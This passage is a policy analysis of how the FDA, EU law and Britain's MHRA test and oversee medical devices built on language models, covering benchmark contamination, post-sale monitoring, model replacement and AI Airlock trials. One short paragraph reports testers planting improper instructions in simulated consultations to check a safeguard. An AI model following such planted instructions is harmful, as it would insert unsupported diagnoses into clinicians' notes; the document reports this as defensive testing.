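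The inference rests on facts about human candidates, and some of them don't hold for models.

### Questions the candidate has seen

A foundation model may have seen the exam questions before, because its training data can include a public benchmark along with the answers. This is called contamination, and it violates the examiner's normal assumption that the questions are new to the candidate. Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions, but 200 of the 1,000 exam questions were in its training data and it has learned the answers. It gets all 200 right, plus 640 of the other 800, for a score of 84%. If the pass mark is 82%, the model passes only because of contamination.

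Students memorize old questions too, but they remember far fewer than language models do, and exam boards keep writing new ones. The FDA could similarly have an independent body write new questions and keep them secret. The body could also compare a device's scores on old and new questions. If the new questions were equally difficult, much higher scores on the old ones would suggest that the device had seen them in training.

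The FDA names two more problems with public benchmarks. They can become saturated, meaning the best systems all score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. They may also be unrepresentative. An exam question usually gives the patient's age and symptoms in a sensible order, while a real patient may write "chest feels weird again" and not mention that it happens on the stairs.

### Uneven ability

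Examiners also rely on human abilities going together. A doctor who can manage a complicated heart rhythm can almost certainly read a dose off a label. Models' abilities go together less predictably. On *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5 was much better at diagnosis than at clinical actions, so someone who tested only its diagnoses would have badly overestimated its ability as an agent.

Suppose an exam has 300 questions, ten on each of 30 topics, and a candidate gets all ten questions on kidney disease right. Those ten answers alone are weak evidence that the candidate knows the topic, because someone who would get a quarter of all kidney questions wrong still has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. If the candidate is a doctor, the other 290 answers help, because a doctor who does well in related subjects is unlikely to be that bad at one. The examiner can't rely on those answers as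 heavily when the candidate is a model.

Models can sit much longer exams than any human candidate could. A company could ask a model 300 questions on each topic, 9,000 in all, and repeat the hardest ones 20 times. Examiners could learn far more about a model from such an exam than they learn about a doctor from a normal one. They would still learn little about topics left out of the exam, so they should keep adding topics from real conversations and complaints.

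Besides passing exams, most US doctors also spend at least three years in supervised training after medical school, where colleagues see how they handle tiredness, mistakes and difficult patients. An exam can be brief because many people have already watched the candidate work. For a new device, clinical confirmation and monitoring would have to supply that experience, and a few hundred conversations with actors are a poor replacement for three years of supervised work.

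### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterward. The agency already has a similar arrangement with a few companies in its TEMPO pilot.

According to the paper, the maker could monitor the device by rerunning the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or parts of the model change. Lenz notes that current quality rules require new verification when a maker changes the design, so a device whose performance drifts without a design change could go without new verification.

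Innolitics, whose clients would save money, asked for this trade at the 2024 committee meeting. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product on one group of people, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as long as the product is on sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Woebot's closure and its retired models give this argument some support.

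But the trade also means that ordinary patients would encounter faults that study volunteers would otherwise have found. An agent that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200 would have a 22% chance of getting through 300 test conversations without a failure, but almost no chance of getting through 3,000. If the FDA accepts the shorter test, such an agent may well go on sale.

Suppose the agent then has 10,000 conversations a week and clinicians read 100 of them. On average, they would find the first dangerous one after reading 200, which takes two weeks. By then the agent would have had about 100 dangerous conversations. If the company had instead limited the agent to 100 conversations a week at first, the clinicians could have read all of them. They would have found the fault in the same two weeks, after about one dangerous conversation.

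The trade is therefore much safer if the maker adds patients only as the evidence grows. Allowing full release on a promise to monitor would save the maker more money, but patients would bear most of the extra risk.

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Software could read all 10,000 conversations, which would remove the delay if it recognized the fault. Clinicians would still have to check conversations it passed. Some harm never appears in a transcript. A patient whom the agent told to stay home may have a heart attack the next day, and the company will learn of it only by following up with the patient.

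### When the vendor changes the model

After changing a device, its maker would rerun the tests the device passed before release. The FDA is considering requirements that range from keeping a record of the change to getting the agency's permission first. A predetermined change control plan is one option.

The paper raises vendor updates as a separate question. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It has also suggested rerunning a standard test every night to detect unannounced updates.

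A nightly test would catch large changes better than small ones. Suppose a device normally fails 15 of 300 test messages. Chance alone would rarely push that above 26, so the company sets an alarm for any night with more than 26 failures. If an update doubles the failure rate, the alarm has about a 75% chance of going off on the first night. If the rate rises from 5% to 6%, that chance is only a few percent, and the company may need weeks of results to notice. Either way, patients will have been using the new version before the company detects the change. Keeping the device on one version prevents this, at least until the vendor retires that version.

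### A confidential file on the model

Device makers often know little about the foundation model they use. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily send the agency a confidential Foundation Model Device Master File. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use and that each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

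According to Innolitics, the file might cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, test results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. Information about the training data would be especially useful for judging benchmark scores, because the FDA could ask whether the data included the exam questions.

The secrecy could keep safety problems hidden from the company designing the safeguards. If the file listed a weakness with children's doses, for example, FDA reviewers would know about it, but that company might not. The agency could ask the company for more tests on children without explaining why, but that would be a poor way to warn it. It would be better for developers to disclose safety problems to their medical customers and keep only trade secrets confidential.

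A voluntary file also depends on developers wanting to take part, and the FDA acknowledges that they may have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small market for companies that sell general-purpose models. Developers might be more interested if device makers began to favor models with a file.

### More than 500 comments

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with widely differing advice. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the respondents.

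In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants clear criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar devices differently. The Chamber, which represents businesses including device makers and developers of foundation models, also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that information to discuss at a future appointment is much less risky than an instruction to change a dose today.

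The Chamber mainly objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate. Those tasks are close to the FDA's own elements, so the two sides may disagree more about what a pass means than about the tests. The Chamber is right that a good score shouldn't be presented as general competence, since a model can do well on some tasks and badly on others. But patients will ask an open-ended agent about things outside its listed tasks, and a company that tests only those tasks won't know how the agent responds.

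Organizations of health care providers want developers, rather than doctors, to be accountable for generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for the model and the tests, which a doctor can't inspect, but less convincing when a hospital adds its own documents or edits the prompt. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among developers, clinicians and institutions.

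The American Medical Association (AMA) called in October for oversight that matches the level of risk, and in November it distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. A device that has passed an exam modeled on a doctor's could make that distinction less clear to patients, even if the FDA never calls the result a license.

### The dispute over legal authority

In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts have doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry that regulators may be confused about their roles. The roles could overlap in Utah, for example, where a state office supervises an agent that the FDA might also consider a device.

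The FDA's usual answer is that it regulates medical devices, whatever technology they use. On that view, an examination is a way to collect evidence about a device, and the agency does not need the power to license anyone. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation.

The monitoring proposals are less well supported, and Lenz thinks the FDA may need new powers to carry them out. Existing guidance already lets the agency authorize some devices while questions about effectiveness remain, if data collected after sale can answer them, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. The agency would also need a practical way to restrict a device quickly if monitoring revealed problems. Otherwise, it would have accepted the uncertainty for little benefit.

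The Chamber also argues that the law already determines a device's class and its route to market, so a high position on the grid shouldn't automatically send a product to a stricter review.

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices that change after authorization, the FDA took more than five years to go from a discussion paper to final guidance, but it had authorized the first change control plans by 2020. It could again develop policy through individual decisions, but other companies can learn from those decisions only if the public summaries describe how the maker tested the language model, and UpDoc's does not.

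## Europe and Britain: when a changed AI device must be assessed again

In the European Union, the maker of any medical device above the lowest risk class generally hires a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to assess products and issue certificates. The maker then puts a CE mark on the device to declare that it meets EU law. No central EU agency authorizes medical devices.

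If the maker changes the device, two laws determine whether it needs another assessment. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 covers all medical devices. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI, though these won't apply to medical devices as a group until August 2028. The two laws have different tests, so switching to a new language model might require a new assessment under one but not the other.

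Britain has its own device rules and has been trying out language-model products with their makers in a supervised test program, the AI Airlock.

### The test in device law

In the MDR, the often-used phrase "significant change" belongs to a temporary rule for older devices. According to the European Commission's proposal to revise the law, devices certified before the MDR can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. They lose this right if the manufacturer makes "significant changes in the design and intended purpose".

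For devices with an MDR certificate, the rule depends on the class. In class III, the highest, the notified body must approve any change that "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or the conditions for its use. Most devices in classes IIa and IIb come under a certificate for the maker's quality system, and the maker must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. The maker's contract with the notified body must also explain how that body will assess changes to a device's design or intended use.

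The maker therefore judges a change first, and the notified body decides what a reported change requires. As under the US rule for 510(k) devices, a class III device may need review even if the new version has passed all its tests.

### The test in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Those requirements include rules on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

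The Act has a special provision for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider" at the first assessment and the technical documentation describes them. This is the closest EU law comes to the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

A frozen language model doesn't learn, so the maker can't use that provision to replace it. But the general definition excludes changes the maker planned at the first assessment, whether or not the system learns. I think a maker could plan a replacement this way, although the Act doesn't specify how much detail the plan would need. A plan with no more detail than "we may switch to a better model" would surely be too vague.

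### A new model for a triage agent

Suppose a company sells a CE-marked agent to general practices. Patients describe their symptoms. The agent asks questions, then proposes an ambulance, a same-day appointment, an appointment this week or care at home. A nurse confirms each proposal before the patient sees it. The notified body has accepted the agent as a class IIb device.

The vendor is retiring the agent's foundation model. On 1,000 test cases, the replacement agrees with a panel of doctors 945 times, compared with 930 for the old model. But it misses two of the 100 emergencies, while the old model missed one.

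Under the MDR, the company would go through these steps:

1. It opens a change request and confirms that the stated intended purpose is the same. Its records under IEC 62304 supply much of the evidence.
2. It considers whether the change could affect safety or performance. The model asks the questions and proposes the urgency, so the answer is yes, even though the average score has improved.
3. It updates the technical documentation, including the model version, risk analysis, test results, clinical evaluation and monitoring plan.
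4. It reports the change to the notified body before release.
5. The notified body decides whether to add the change to the existing certificate or carry out a fuller assessment.

The AI Act, once it applies, requires a separate analysis:

1. The company checks whether its first assessment under the Act covered a replacement model. If the documentation described the replacement, its tests and its limits, and this one stays within them, there is no substantial modification.
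2. If not, the company considers whether the new model affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It could argue that a more accurate model still meets every requirement. The notified body could reply that the extra missed emergency needs investigating, although a difference of one case may be due to chance.
3. If compliance or the intended purpose is affected, the system needs a new assessment. If not, the company records its reasons, since a national authority may later disagree.

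| Change to the triage agent | Device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model, planned in the first assessment | Probably needs the notified body's review | No new assessment |
| Replacement model, not planned | Probably needs the notified body's review | New assessment if compliance is affected |
| New hosting service that stops keeping the required logs | May not matter if care is unaffected | Breaks a requirement, so the company must fix it |
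| New model also recommends drug doses, and the company advertises this | New intended purpose, so needs review | New intended purpose, so needs a new assessment unless planned |

The first row matters most to companies that use hosted models. A plan under the AI Act doesn't remove their duties under device law, so a company could prepare for its model to be replaced and still have to wait for its notified body to assess the change.

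The company may at least know more about the replacement model than a US maker would. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. In the US, the file the FDA has suggested would be voluntary.

### The law in December 2026

High-risk rules were due to start applying to many AI systems in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates below come from the recitals (explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

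| Measure | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Law, already applies | – |
| AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses | Law, not yet applicable | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in medical devices | Law, not yet applicable | August 2, 2028 |
| Making device law the main framework for medical AI | Proposal | None |

The triage agent might fall under the earlier date. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which could cover the agent if a hospital used it in its emergency department. Under the Omnibus, a product in both categories should follow the assessment procedure in device law, but that doesn't settle which date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one, in 2027.

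If the company sold its first agent before the Act's high-risk requirements start to apply, it can keep selling the same model of device without meeting them until it makes a "significant change to the design". This exemption may be short for an agent that uses a hosted model. Under Microsoft's 18-month retirement policy, for example, an agent on sale in July 2028 would probably need a new hosted model by early 2030. If that counts as a significant design change, the whole agent would have to comply with the Act. The allowance for planned changes may not help, because the changes have to be planned in a first assessment under the Act, which the agent would never have had.

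Assessors could also be in short supply. The Omnibus allows notified bodies for medical devices to assess AI Act compliance, under certain conditions, for 18 months, until January 2028. The Act's rules for devices start six months later, by which time those bodies will need a separate designation under the Act.

Device makers had wanted a simpler arrangement. The EU removed machinery from the group of products directly subject to the high-risk requirements but kept medical devices in it. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from the trade association MedTech Europe describes the result as parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law. The Commission can now limit AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection, and it must publish guidelines by August 1, 2027, on reducing the burden. Guidance from the EU's group of device regulators already covers how the two laws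 interact, but Mirto and colleagues note that it isn't legally binding.

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council adopt it, makers have to plan for both laws.

### A certified language-model product

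At least one product built on a language model has a European certificate from a notified body. In April 2025 the German association VDE (2025) announced that Prof. Valmed had become the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to be certified in class IIb. VDE had worked with the company on the project, so it isn't a neutral observer.

Prof. Valmed supports medical professionals in decisions such as diagnosis. Its language model searches a database of validated medical sources and answers with references, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. A doctor who asks about a drug for a patient with kidney disease can open the source and check the answer. This makes errors easier to find, but an answer can still misstate a genuine guideline that it cites.

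Software belongs in class IIb if an error in the information it gives could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and in class III if the error could lead to death or irreversible harm.

The certificate shows that a notified body accepted the maker's evidence, but it doesn't state how often answers misstate their sources, how the assessors judged those answers, or what tests a replacement model would have to pass. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the maker of a class IIb chatbot doesn't have to publish one. The FDA at least published a short summary for UpDoc.

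### What Britain's AI Airlock found

In 2024, Britain's MHRA started the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies test products with the regulator's help and look for problems in the rules. Four of 40 applicants completed the pilot, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The pilot products included Automedica's SmartGuideline, a decision-support tool that MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes, and a Philips program that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports.

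The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the second phase, in which seven products took part. Three used language models: TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes; Numan's Nu & Aegis, which talks to people about weight loss; and NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which summarizes hospital stays.

TORTUS listens to a consultation and writes a note for the clinician to review. Its maker, TORTUS AI, certifies it as class I, the lowest device class, which needs no outside assessment. Its intended purpose excludes diagnosis and treatment decisions. In the Airlock, the company counted how often notes contained unsupported statements that could influence such decisions. For example, a note might list "probable angina" when the doctor never mentioned it.

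Something of this kind appeared in about 39% of real notes without safeguards and 20% with them. The main safeguard compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript doesn't support.

The company's own account, in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), uses a different measure that sounds much better. The same safeguard reduced the share of affected passages from 2.9% to 1.3%. The two sets of figures are consistent if a typical note has about 17 passages and errors occur independently:

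1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁷ ≈ 39%

1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁷ ≈ 20%

An error rate of 1.3% per passage can therefore mean that one note in five has a problem. The rate per note is more useful to a doctor, who signs whole notes.

A second safeguard was meant to block improper instructions, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. It worked in simulated consultations where testers planted such instructions, but had no significant effect in real use because clinicians rarely typed any. The simulated test was still worth running because it covered foreseeable misuse, but it poorly predicted the safeguard's benefit in everyday use.

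Numan took part only in a workshop, where its product raised a different problem. Participants considered several features that each seemed low-risk: a memory of the user's history, blood test results reviewed by a clinician, and personal advice. Together, these made the product look like a medical device. A company that assesses each feature separately could miss this.

The MHRA also warns that human review may weaken as people come to trust a product. The triage agent's safety depends on a nurse, so if the nurse starts confirming every proposal without reading it, the risk rises even though the software hasn't changed. The regulator concludes that the technical type of a change isn't enough to judge it by. Removing a clinician's confirmation may be significant even if the model stays the same, while replacing a model may be minor or major depending on how different the new one is.

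Of the three language-model products, only TORTUS was tested on real consultations, and it doesn't talk to patients. The MHRA launched a separate Airlock for AI in mental health on November 23, 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, and companies can now apply.

### A trial change plan

NHS England used the Airlock to try out a predetermined change control plan on Safe Summarisation. Its team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran both versions on two weeks of synthetic clinical notes. Another language model scored the summaries, and a statistical test compared the two sets of scores.

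Before running the test, the team also compared the models' designs. It noted that the older model refused sensitive material more often, so the new one might include descriptions of overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out. Under the plan, clinicians would review any such additions.

The team had set its expectations in advance:

| Measure | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
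| Completeness | Significant improvement | Improved |
| Groundedness (whether the notes support the summary) | Significant improvement | No significant change |
| Conciseness | Not significantly worse | Improved |
| Readability | Not significantly worse | Worse |

The new model failed these criteria if they are applied strictly. The MHRA case study instead treats the fall in readability as a signal for people to interpret, and suggests that the new model had included more information. That explanation is reasonable, but a plan is useful only if its criteria can stop a release. The team could have set a limit on how far readability may fall, or decided beforehand that clinicians could accept less readable summaries if they were more complete.

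Another flaw in the groundedness criterion was that its score had no room to improve, since it stayed at the maximum of 1.0 when the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times. Completeness scores varied widely between runs, and the team concluded that its measure of completeness was probably inadequate.

It therefore developed an alternative. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question from the original notes and again from the summary, and software compares the answers. If the notes mention a penicillin allergy and the summary doesn't, the two answers will differ. Clinicians can check this method more easily than a general completeness score, but it can't detect a missing fact that none of the questions covers.

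To test whether monitoring would detect a change in the patients, the team also introduced an invented disease halfway through a four-week simulation. The scores didn't reveal the change, partly because the summarizer could infer the disease from the surrounding text and partly because the scoring model had no information about it either. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes.

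NHS England concludes that a change plan is feasible in principle but unproven in live use. The experiment involved no real patient notes and no clinicians working under time pressure.

### Britain's draft rule on planned changes

British law relies on an older test of whether a change is significant, and the MHRA acknowledges that companies find the guidance dated and hard to apply to AI. In May 2026 the regulator published draft regulations that would introduce predetermined change control plans for medical software. An approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, would have to approve the plan before the manufacturer could use it. The manufacturer could then make the changes listed in the plan without full recertification, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*.

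The British plan would be part of device law itself, unlike the EU's. If the triage company had an approved British plan that covered its replacement model, it could release the model in Britain after passing the agreed tests. In the EU, the company would still have to meet the MDR's requirements even if it had planned the same replacement under the AI Act.

The draft provisions apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which excludes class I devices. TORTUS is in class I, and NHS England intends to put Safe Summarisation there too. The provisions would therefore not cover the product that provided Britain's most detailed trial of a change plan for a language model, and NHS England would decide for itself whether a replacement model was good enough.
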